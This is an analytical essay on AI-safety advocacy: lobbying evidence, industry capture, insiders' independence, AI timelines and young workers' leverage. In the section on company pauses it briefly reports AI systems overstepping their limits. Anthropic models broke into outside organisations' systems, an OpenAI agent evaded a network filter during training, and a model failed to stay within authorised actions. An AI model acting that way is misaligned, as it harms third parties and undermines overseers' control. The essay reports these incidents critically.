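Officials also tend to think that people who disagree with them know less. In a survey experiment with local officials, Bergan and two colleagues found that a writer could partly overcome this by summarising and citing a study, which led officials to give the writer more credit for understanding the issue. The experiment measured officials' opinions of the writer, not their votes, but citing a source takes little effort.

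These trials measured different outcomes (meetings, tweets and votes), so comparing a threefold gain in senior meetings with a 12-point gain in votes can't show that donors have more influence than constituents. None of the trials had donors and ordinary constituents compete for the same votes.

### From percentage points to votes

Suppose a student group gets constituents to call 40 legislators, and the calls raise each legislator's chance of voting for a bill by 12 percentage points. On average, about five more of them would vote for it (40 × 0.12 = 4.8). The Michigan House has 110 members, and a bill needs 56 votes to pass, so five extra votes would change the outcome only if the bill otherwise had between 51 and 55 supporters.

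If the true effect is a quarter of that, or 3 percentage points, the same calls produce 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 votes. The campaign then changes the outcome only if the bill is about one vote short. For a well-known AI bill with organised opponents, the smaller effect seems the safer guess.

It also matters which 40 legislators the group chooses. If 30 already support the bill, half of the other ten would need to change their minds to produce the five extra votes. A group with limited time should find out who is undecided before it starts.

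The Michigan figure could be far too high for the House of Commons. In June 2026 the most popular failed amendment to the cyber security bill lost by 162 votes to the government's 250 or so. A 12-point shift among everyone who voted would have moved about 50 MPs and defeated the government. Nobody familiar with party whips, who tell MPs how to vote, would expect a few phone calls to do that. A 3-point shift would have moved about 12 MPs, and the government would still have won by more than 60 votes.

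### What a changed vote costs

*Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the two trials of constituent contact to estimate the price of changing a law. Its median estimates are 17,000 messages to change one outcome in the Michigan legislature and 2.2 million to change one in the US Congress. With volunteers' time included, the costs are $440,000 and $58 million. The second sum is close to what Public First says it spent on the 2026 midterms.

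The method is to estimate how far one message shifts the vote, then use congressional records to estimate how often a shift of that size would change a result. (The formula in the post multiplies by the number of legislators. It ought to divide, because one message goes to one legislator, and the published results are so large that the underlying model presumably does.)

The Michigan figure is plausible. At 12 points for 22 calls, 17,000 calls would change about 93 votes. Most of those votes would be on bills that were going to pass or fail anyway, so one changed outcome per 93 changed votes is reasonable. The post uses smaller effects than the trials found, so by its estimate the calls would change fewer votes.

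The figure for Congress is harder to reproduce. The post says it scaled up the Michigan figure by population, then doubled the result because Congress gets more attention. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, so those steps give about 68 times as many messages, or about 1.2 million. The published figure is about 130 times the Michigan one, so other assumptions in the model must account for the difference.

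The weakest assumption is that every message adds the same amount. There was no sign of this in the Michigan trial, where legislators who got 65 calls responded slightly less than those who got fewer. If the first call produced the whole effect, a campaign could get the same result with about a twentieth of the messages. If a legislator has already decided, or already gets thousands of messages a week, another thousand may have no effect. According to the post, the evidence is weak, the estimate applies only to campaigns of ordinary size, and nobody should expect to force a bill through by sending millions of messages. Its 90 percent range for Congress, 810,000 to 17 million messages, relies on the same assumption, so it doesn't reflect how wrong that assumption might be.

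Someone also has to persuade people to write. In 2019 the People's Vote campaign, which wanted a second referendum on Brexit, ran a trial with 119,362 supporters whose MPs hadn't backed one. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high* (Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues) reports that 3.4 percent of those sent an email asking them to write to their MP did so, compared with 0.1 percent of those who weren't sent one. The emails produced 3,344 extra messages to 346 MPs, about ten each. At the same rate, 17,000 messages would take emails to roughly half a million supporters, and 2.2 million messages would take emails to about 67 million.

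The campaign showed that ordinary people will write about a famous issue if somebody asks and makes it easy. The researchers didn't test whether any MP changed position. Emails from ControlAI's subscribers won it hardly any signatures, which suggests that few MPs change position in response.

### What these studies leave untested

None of these experiments involved a bill on AI. A state bill on how companies report safety incidents may be as obscure as Michigan's bullying law was, so a few calls could matter. A federal bill to override state AI laws is much more prominent, and many members of Congress have already taken a position on it.

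Also, none of them measured votes in a national legislature while the other side was spending heavily. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024) looks at 666 votes in the US House between 2005 and 2018. Representatives were more likely to vote against their constituents the more money they had received from groups on the opposing side, especially when a disaster or other big news story was distracting the public. Donors may have given to members who already agreed with them, so this doesn't prove that money changed the votes. But it suggests that constituents are most likely to lose out when the public isn't paying attention, which counts against the advice to concentrate on obscure bills.

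The trials also took place before AI made it easy to send large numbers of messages. A letter counts partly because writing it takes effort. *Using AI to Streamline Your Political Advocacy* advises supporters to let a chatbot draft their emails and to review each one before sending it. If every side does this, an office will get far more mail and learn less from it about how much anyone cares. Staff may then pay more attention to contact that still takes effort. Senior congressional staff surveyed in 2011 ranked visits first and form letters below lobbyists, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. Staff have an obvious reason to tell constituents that they matter, but a student who lives nearby may still do better to visit in person.

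A trial would have to be much bigger to settle more of this. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 12-point effect, a simple comparison needs about 270 legislators in each of two groups. Detecting a 3-point effect takes about 4,400 in each, or 8,800 in total, and the United States has only about 7,400 state legislators. But party and past votes predict most of what legislators do. If adjusting for them removed three quarters of the random variation, about 1,100 in each group would be enough. That total of 2,200 is about the membership of 15 legislatures the size of Michigan's. Following several AI bills in each state would help further.

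A coalition of advocacy groups could run such a trial in one year's sessions. For each bill, it would randomly choose which legislators heard from constituents. With enough states, it could divide the contacted legislators again, so that some got five messages that people wrote themselves, some got five that a chatbot drafted for real constituents, and some got fifty. The researchers would publish their plan beforehand and count recorded votes. They could also note how much opponents spent in each state, though they couldn't assign that spending at random.

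ControlAI could run a simpler test by itself. It can't brief every politician at once, so it could randomly choose which ones to contact this year and which to contact next year, then compare the two groups' speeches, questions and votes. The results would include everyone it had emailed, even those who never replied.

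## Do people who go inside keep their independence?

In the lobbying experiments, a staffer who worked in the legislature raised support for veterans' bills, while a visiting veteran with the same information didn't. Working inside an institution seems to give people influence, but this helps the cause they came for only if they still believe in it a few years later and are willing to say so. People who advise against joining an AI company often predict that the company will change the recruit before the recruit changes the company. Officials and academics who deal with the industry face similar pressures.

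### How people lose their independence

Capture happens when people meant to check an industry come to serve its interests. Bribery is rarely the cause, and people more often lose their independence in one of five other ways.

- Selection in hiring. Companies tend to hire people who believe in what they are doing, and employees who stop believing tend to leave. 80,000 Hours warns applicants that most staff who praise a company are being honest, but that the company has selected them for believing in its decisions.
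- Pay and equity. Employees often have to stay for years before all their shares are theirs, so leaving early is expensive. People call this "golden handcuffs". The shares are also worth more if the company grows.
- Social pressure. People drift towards the views of those they eat lunch with. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely at the leading companies, where many staff are at least somewhat worried, and points out that colleagues can also change a person's mind with good arguments.
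- Dependence on the company's computers and data. A researcher who can't work without them has a reason not to annoy whoever provides them.
- The hope of a later job. An official who might want to work for a company next year has the same reason.

An institution can change through who leaves and who is hired, even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a company's 100 employees are worried about its direction. Over a year, 15 of the worried employees and 5 of the others leave, and only 5 of the 20 replacements are worried. The worried group shrinks from 50 to 40. A survey at the end of the year would give the same result if nobody had left and the company had persuaded ten of the worried employees that its direction was fine.

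To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask recruits the same questions before they start and every year afterwards, even if they leave. The studies below didn't do this, so they are better evidence of what insiders feel able to do than of whether their beliefs have changed.

### What engineers do about their concerns

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people in 2022 about their ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. How far a concern got depended on how much of the business it threatened.

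One engineer found an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes. A series of accidents had made everyone nervous, and the firm investigated thoroughly. On another job, he had to round down map coordinates in software that decided who could buy insurance. The rounding would have wrongly excluded some homeowners, so he suggested adding a third answer, "maybe", for houses near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer, at a payday lender, saw no point in raising his objection because it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

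An employee who thinks a frontier AI company shouldn't be building its main product has little chance of changing that from inside, much like an engineer at a payday lender who objects to payday loans. An employee who finds a flaw in a safety test has a better chance of getting it fixed, especially just after an accident.

Engineers could also succeed by giving managers a business reason. One worried that software for identifying faces would end up in surveillance systems. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it, and they switched to the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. Outright refusal sometimes worked too. An engineer who feared that a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered. Resigning stopped a project only when the engineer was hard to replace.

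Savings, parents who could help or a lack of dependants made it easier to act, while debts, families and work visas made it harder. A few respondents found it difficult to object because their boss was nice to them, and one interviewee said that working remotely had helped because he cared less what his manager thought.

The participants volunteered because they had concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. They had been coding for 17 years on average, so a new graduate would probably have less leverage than most of them. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time. Belfield had credited the AI community's successes to its shared culture, but none of the interviewees who worked on AI felt part of anything organised.

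*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley. It asked what they would do if pressured to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a feature that could help to spy on citizens. Most (74 percent) said they would comply, while 26 percent said they would refuse or take the matter higher. The question was hypothetical and the sample wasn't random. People also like to appear principled in surveys, so the real rate of refusal could well be lower.

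The same survey found that 38 percent of developers at small start-ups thought their product was doing society more harm than good, compared with 11 percent at large firms. The large firms' products may be less harmful, but their staff may also be more loyal or more careful about what they admit.

### Managers who look to the level above

Product managers set a team's priorities and prepare its work for release. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product jobs, mostly in the United States and Britain. The managers saw themselves as guardrails, keeping to standards that senior leaders had set, rather than as gatekeepers who could stop a product on their own judgement. One trusted that colleagues had already approved the tools he used. So although engineers often think that product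 managers have the power to act on a concern, it can pass through several people without reaching anyone who thinks it is theirs to deal with.

Pay and promotion add to this pressure. One manager explained that promotions depended on shipping products, so anyone who held a product back was hurting their career. About 80 percent of those surveyed had taken at least one precaution with generative AI, but mostly ones that took little effort. About 47 percent had taken steps to protect private data, while only 14 percent had done adversarial testing, deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

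Costly precautions were more common where leaders were committed to them or the company had a written policy. The study describes some practices as up to 14 times more likely in these cases, which overstates the result. The figure is an odds ratio, and it comes only from the link between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing. If 5 percent of people without a policy did such testing, odds 14 times as high would mean about 42 percent of people with one did, or between eight and nine times the share. Most of the other ratios are between about 2 and 4. Companies that already care about testing may also be more likely to write policies, so the policy may not be the cause.

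Many of those surveyed worked in fields far from frontier AI, such as manufacturing and retail, but their answers fit the engineers' stories. A junior employee can do small things alone, but delaying a product takes support from senior leaders, so whom they choose to work for matters a great deal.

People hired specifically to raise concerns have the same problem. Smith and colleagues cite research by Ali and Christin (2023) and others, who found that in-house ethics specialists spent much of their time bargaining with product managers for resources and presenting ethical changes as product improvements. They could also lose their jobs. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) says Google fired Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics work, while she was trying to publish a paper on the harms of large language models. Google said she had resigned. Microsoft later laid off one of its ethics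 teams, saying it had moved such work into its product teams.

### Capture in AI policy

The word "capture" usually refers to governments. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence that results in a policy against the public interest. This excludes lobbying that leads to a good law and bad laws that officials came up with on their own. The definition is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for regulation.

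Researchers held 17 interviews in early 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees didn't think US policy was already captured by industry, though many worried about how much influence it had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Companies using regulation to keep out competitors, which had been Raji's objection to licensing, came up in only three interviews.

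The most common worry, raised in 15 interviews, was agenda-setting, or influence over which questions officials ask. For example, when companies publish their own safety policies, lawmakers may treat those policies as the natural starting point for a law. Something like this may have happened with California's SB 53, which requires safety plans that many companies were already writing.

The experts also discussed the hope of a later job in industry. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, left for Microsoft, which later became the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. In France, Cédric O had been a high-level official known for criticising the technology industry. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. The experts disagreed about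 how serious the problem was in the United States. One predicted that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be in great demand afterwards. A fellow who helps to draft a bill could therefore get a job offer from industry.

A former congressional staffer said that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That could be capture, or the experts may know which proposals won't work. It could happen whether a foundation or a company pays the expert's salary.

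Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed. They searched news coverage of major AI events for 27 known patterns of corporate influence, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. They found 249 instances, most often attempts to shape public debate or get around existing law. They want policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency, but a count of reported attempts doesn't show how many succeeded. The two studies are compatible, because one is based on experts' answers about results and the other on a count of methods.

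### Company money in universities

Some students meet these pressures before they have a job. Ten of the interviews by Wei and colleagues raised the capture of academics by industry. Few universities can afford the computing power to study the largest models, so researchers work with companies and may end up choosing questions that those companies find useful. A company can also select academics who already agree with it and offer them professorships, time off teaching or seats on advisory boards, so it can gain influence even if every academic involved is entirely sincere.

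AI papers funded by large technology companies also get more citations than publicly funded or unfunded ones, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). They draw on more recent work and on a more closed circle of research. The companies may be funding the best laboratories, which would explain the extra citations without any improper influence. Even so, a student who wants to be noticed has a reason to pick a subject that the industry funds.

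Researchers need data as well as money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies control much of the data scientists would use to study the effects of those companies' products, and that the findings could lead to the companies being regulated. Public funding wouldn't solve this unless researchers also had a right to the data.

There is less evidence on doctoral students. Companies pay for some doctorates through fellowships and hire doctoral students as interns, so a student can depend on one company for income, computing power and a first job. A study of citations can't show whether such a student quietly drops a critical project. Before accepting the money, students can ask whether the company may delay or veto a paper, and whether they could finish the degree without its computers.

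### Anthropic's dropped pledge

If cautious employees keep both their views and some influence, their companies should sometimes give up something significant for safety. There are examples from 2026 both for and against this.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, when a rewritten version of its responsible scaling policy took effect. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that if the company lacked a significant lead over a competitor, it would no longer pause.

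Competition is the obvious explanation, since the new condition is about competitors, and that makes this the sceptics' best case. Judging by the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, Anthropic has more worried staff for its size than its main rivals, yet it still gave up its firmest promise. A promise to stop is easy to keep while models are weak and much harder as they approach the danger level, so a company that finds reasons to drop one late invites suspicion.

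Anthropic's defenders can reply that if one careful company stops, a less careful one takes the lead. Many of its staff probably believed this when they joined. If so, the decision doesn't show that working there changed their minds. The company was also still making sacrifices for its principles. In the same month, it accepted the Pentagon's punishment rather than give up its limits on military use.

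### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later, so the pause can't have delayed the release for long.

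Anthropic's pause also followed break-ins by its models. At the end of July, it disclosed that they had got into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused work again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the pause to an agent that slipped past a network filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Staff may have had more say this time, because somebody had to decide that a fairly small breach justified stopping so much work. But a senator had opened an investigation of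 OpenAI earlier that month, and another incident would have hurt the company.

The shelved model is the best evidence that people who go inside can keep their independence. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In the tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Outsiders couldn't have known this. Employees ran the tests and reported a bad result, and the company gave up a release. It also had commercial reasons to do so, since it was raising money and a product that broke into customers' systems would have scared off investors. Shelving a model also doesn't stop a company from releasing it later.

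Meta is a rough comparison. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down, yet he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). So a company probably doesn't need unusually cautious leaders to hold back a model. Fear of accidents, lawsuits and investigations may be enough.

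A junior employee may have written the test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, or noticed the agent that got past the filter, but nobody has publicly traced any of these decisions to one. Junior employees could still have influenced decisions that the company made for commercial reasons. The engineers in Widder's study occasionally got their way by showing managers that what they wanted also served the company's interests, and a failed safety test is a good way to show that in a year of break-ins. Influence is harder when a test result would cost the company a lot and no outsider is watching, and none of these episodes was such a case.

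### Safeguards for individuals

80,000 Hours recommends having friends outside the company and enough money to leave, and it suggests that researchers and engineers spend some of their working time with an outside safety group if they can. It also tells employees to notice if their role changes into one they wouldn't have accepted. Before starting, a recruit can go further by writing down what would make them quit and setting a date to review the decision with someone who doesn't work there.

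Nobody seems to have tested whether any of this keeps AI staff independent. The best direct evidence is for savings, which engineers in Widder's study said had made it easier to act. They were explaining their own behavior afterwards, but the explanation is plausible, and savings are useful anyway.

Evidence from other parts of life supports setting limits in advance. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006) combined 94 tests of plans in the form "if this happens, I will do that" and found that people who made such plans were considerably more likely to do what they intended. But the tests covered everyday goals such as exercising, and giving up a highly paid career is much harder.

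Some evidence also supports setting a review date. For *Heads or Tails* (2021), the economist Steven Levitt invited people who couldn't decide on a big change, such as quitting a job, to let a coin toss on a website decide. Those whose toss came up in favor of the change were more likely to make it, and they reported being happier six months later. Undecided people may therefore tend to stay put too long. However, the participants were volunteers, and their happiness doesn't show whether leaving helped anyone else.

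Employers could also help staff think about these questions. In *Design Concept*, Reis (2026) proposes software that takes technology workers through an interactive story about technology and international politics, followed by a workshop of up to an hour with colleagues. The design is untested, and it is still unclear how to tell whether it has made anyone reflect. The engineers in Widder's study already had concerns but lacked the power to act on them, and an office workshop is unlikely to provide that power.

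Anthropic's pledge shows the weakness of a limit that only its author can enforce. A person can rewrite a private rule as easily as a company can rewrite its policy, and will probably have good arguments for doing so. Rewriting the rule is a little harder if the person has given a copy to two friends outside the company and agreed to explain any change to them.

Even a rule that someone keeps may turn out to be poor. For example, an Anthropic employee might have resolved to leave if the company ever dropped its promise to pause. They would have resigned in February 2026 and been gone by the summer, when Anthropic paused its riskier training. A better rule might have been to review the job within a month of any such change, with the friends present and the resignation letter already written.

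## How long newcomers have, and how much bargaining power

Kiri Wagstaff had worked at NASA for about two decades before she helped write a Senate bill, while Sneha Revanur founded Encode at 15. Spending years gaining seniority makes sense only if the important decisions about AI will still be open afterward and companies and officials will still need people.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast, the date he thinks is as likely to be too early as too late, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was that AI had improved at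 programming faster than they expected.

In August, AI Futures Project added a simpler calculation. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made engineers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 times their speed without it. He also guessed that this gain doubles every five months, and that the automated coder arrives when engineers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

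Small changes to the guesses move that date a long way. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought the true figure was higher. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2 delays the automated coder by a year, and starting from 2 but doubling every ten months delays it to early 2030. The group's forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so an agreement to slow down would make them too early. A third author, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035.

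The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date, but for a much harder achievement. In April and May, the institute asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, and they gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, said 2047.

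The two forecasts can both be right, because an AI company could replace its programmers long before AI outperformed nearly every lawyer and accountant. But the different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Halstead thinks that, once AI also speeds up work on computer hardware, going from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work is quite unlikely to take more than five years.

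The panel may be too cautious about programming. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR listed a model that had reached 3.1 hours. That isn't strong evidence about the panel's 2050 forecast, which depends on many other kinds of work.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds none of them especially reliable, although all five have shortened their estimates in recent years. Individual forecasters moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. Kokotajlo's median estimate moved by more than a year in three months. A student who plans around one date will probably have to change the plan before finishing a degree.

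### A doctorate, a fellowship or immediate advocacy

Suppose a student is choosing in late 2026 between a five-year doctorate, a one-year policy fellowship and going straight into advocacy, all starting in January 2027. The numbers are invented. The advocate achieves 1 unit of useful influence a year. The fellow achieves 0.5 during the fellowship and 2 a year after it. The doctoral student achieves 0.2 a year until graduation and 4 a year after that. Work counts only until the date at the top of each column, on the assumption that by then AI has advanced so far that the decisions the student hoped to influence no longer matter.

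| Choice | Until mid-2028 | Until mid-2030 | Until January 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 1.5 | 3.5 | 23 |
| Fellowship, then policy work | 1.5 | 5.5 | 44.5 |
| Doctorate, then research or advice | 0.3 | 0.7 | 73 |
| Fellowship, then doctorate | 0.6 | 1.0 | 69.5 |

The fellowship is the safest choice when the date is uncertain. If time runs out in 2028 or 2030, it achieves at least as much as any other option, and it doesn't rule out a doctorate later. If the 2050 date is right, a student who does the fellowship first achieves about 5 percent less than one who goes straight into the doctorate. If either early date is right, going straight into the doctorate achieves a fifth or less of what the best option would.

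The 2050 date gives a student far more years in which to do good than the mid-2028 date does. If a year's work were worth the same whenever it happened, even a one in ten chance of 2050 and a nine in ten chance of mid-2028 would make the doctorate the best bet. But a year's work is probably worth more now, while few people are doing it and governments haven't settled their rules. Suppose the two dates are equally likely, and the student can tell by the end of the fellowship which is right. Starting with the fellowship is then the better choice if a year of work before mid-2028 is worth at least about three times as much as a later one. Nobody will know for certain by then, so the early work would have to be worth more than that.

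The comparison also assumes that a fellowship teaches more than a year of campaigning does. If the advocate also achieved 2 units a year after the first year, advocacy would beat the fellowship at all three dates. The fellowship programmes' alumni figures can't show which assumption is right.

The cut-off dates make the doctorate look worse than it is. Legislators will still have decisions to make after an AI company lays off its programmers, and may be more eager to make them. Doctoral students can also organise during the degree, as Nathan Kim has at Michigan, or leave early. On the other hand, 4 units a year may be too generous. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AI to succeed 80 percent of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2028. A doctorate begun in 2027 would end after both dates. If it mainly taught the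 student to write code and run experiments, those skills could be worth little by graduation. The degree would keep more of its value if it led officials to trust the student's knowledge of a subject.

Fellowships are also hard to get, especially for new graduates. Applying takes only weeks, so a student can start campaigning while applying and keep campaigning if the application fails.

### Whether young workers are losing leverage

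Newcomers lose more by waiting if their bargaining power is shrinking. Belfield credited much of AI workers' past success to a shortage of talent, and there are signs that companies now need fewer beginners.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month and ranks occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 against 110, if both started at 100). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

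Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2 percent, so the gap doesn't mean that a fifth of young workers have lost their jobs. It opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more. Base pay hasn't shown a similar change.

Several things other than AI could explain the gap:

- Higher interest rates discourage hiring, but adjusting for how strongly they affect each occupation makes almost no difference. The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations stays at about 18 percentage points.
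- Remote work explains a little. Adjusting for it cuts the gap to about 15 points.
- Education explains much more. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for all three factors leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance.
- Young people's employment in exposed and less exposed jobs had already moved apart around the pandemic, although the gap was back to roughly its earlier level by November 2022.

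The education result is hard to interpret. Employers may want fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. The economists' own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, warns that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

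Some evidence suggests that AI plays a part. The gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and the falls are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them work. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. But those researchers date the effects from 2022, and ChatGPT can't have caused any before December of that year.

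An applicant gains little bargaining power by refusing an entry-level job when many others are applying for it, whether AI or interest rates increased the competition.

### Junior hiring and automated research at Anthropic

Payroll records for the whole economy are a poor guide to hiring at the few companies that build frontier models. At Anthropic, junior technical hiring has fallen from 27 percent to 9 percent, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* If those figures are shares of all technical hires, the drop doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs for beginners, because a company that tripled its technical hiring over the same period would have hired as many juniors as before.

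If the number of junior jobs did fall that far elsewhere, though, pledges not to apply would lose most of their remaining influence. In the earlier example, Google would stand to lose seven recruits instead of 22.

Anthropic also says its AI model, Claude, "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous. Anthropic based the measure on Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so outsiders can't easily check it.

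METR's November review gives some independent support. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the review found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI. But Anthropic's researchers still used the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements.

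Automation may be shifting bargaining power from newcomers to senior staff. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once on its main internal platform, and Business Today reports that agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If someone who directs many agents walks out, more work stops than when that person worked alone. This shift would make it more important for young workers to organise with senior colleagues.

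Senior staff may not keep this advantage for long. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* identifies judgement about which problems are worth solving as the main thing Claude still lacked. Since then, AI Futures Project has cited preliminary tests in which a newer model, Claude Opus 5, matched human experts in research judgement, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

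### Political jobs and constituents

Nobody seems to have published similar hiring figures for safety nonprofits or legislators' offices. The nearest evidence is that Congress had more openings than AAAS had fellows to fill, which suggests that its offices could have used more people with technical knowledge.

Some junior political work is easy to automate. A chatbot can summarise a bill, draft a memo or answer a voter's letter. Offices may come to need fewer legislative correspondents, and that job is one of the few in politics open to new graduates.

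Advising a legislator is harder to automate because the legislator has to trust the adviser. In the experiment on veterans' bills, the same information seemed to raise support only when the legislature's own staffer delivered it. AI can supply that information but can't easily gain the staffer's standing with legislators. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a loosely similar pattern in the wider economy, where employment of experienced workers has grown faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. They didn't study legislatures, so this is only an analogy.

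Constituents' influence depends even less on skills that AI could replace. Michigan legislators seem to have listened to the callers because they were voters, not because they were experts. A first-year student already has the same vote as a professor. Chatbot-written mail may make letters count for less, but voters can still attend town meetings in person.
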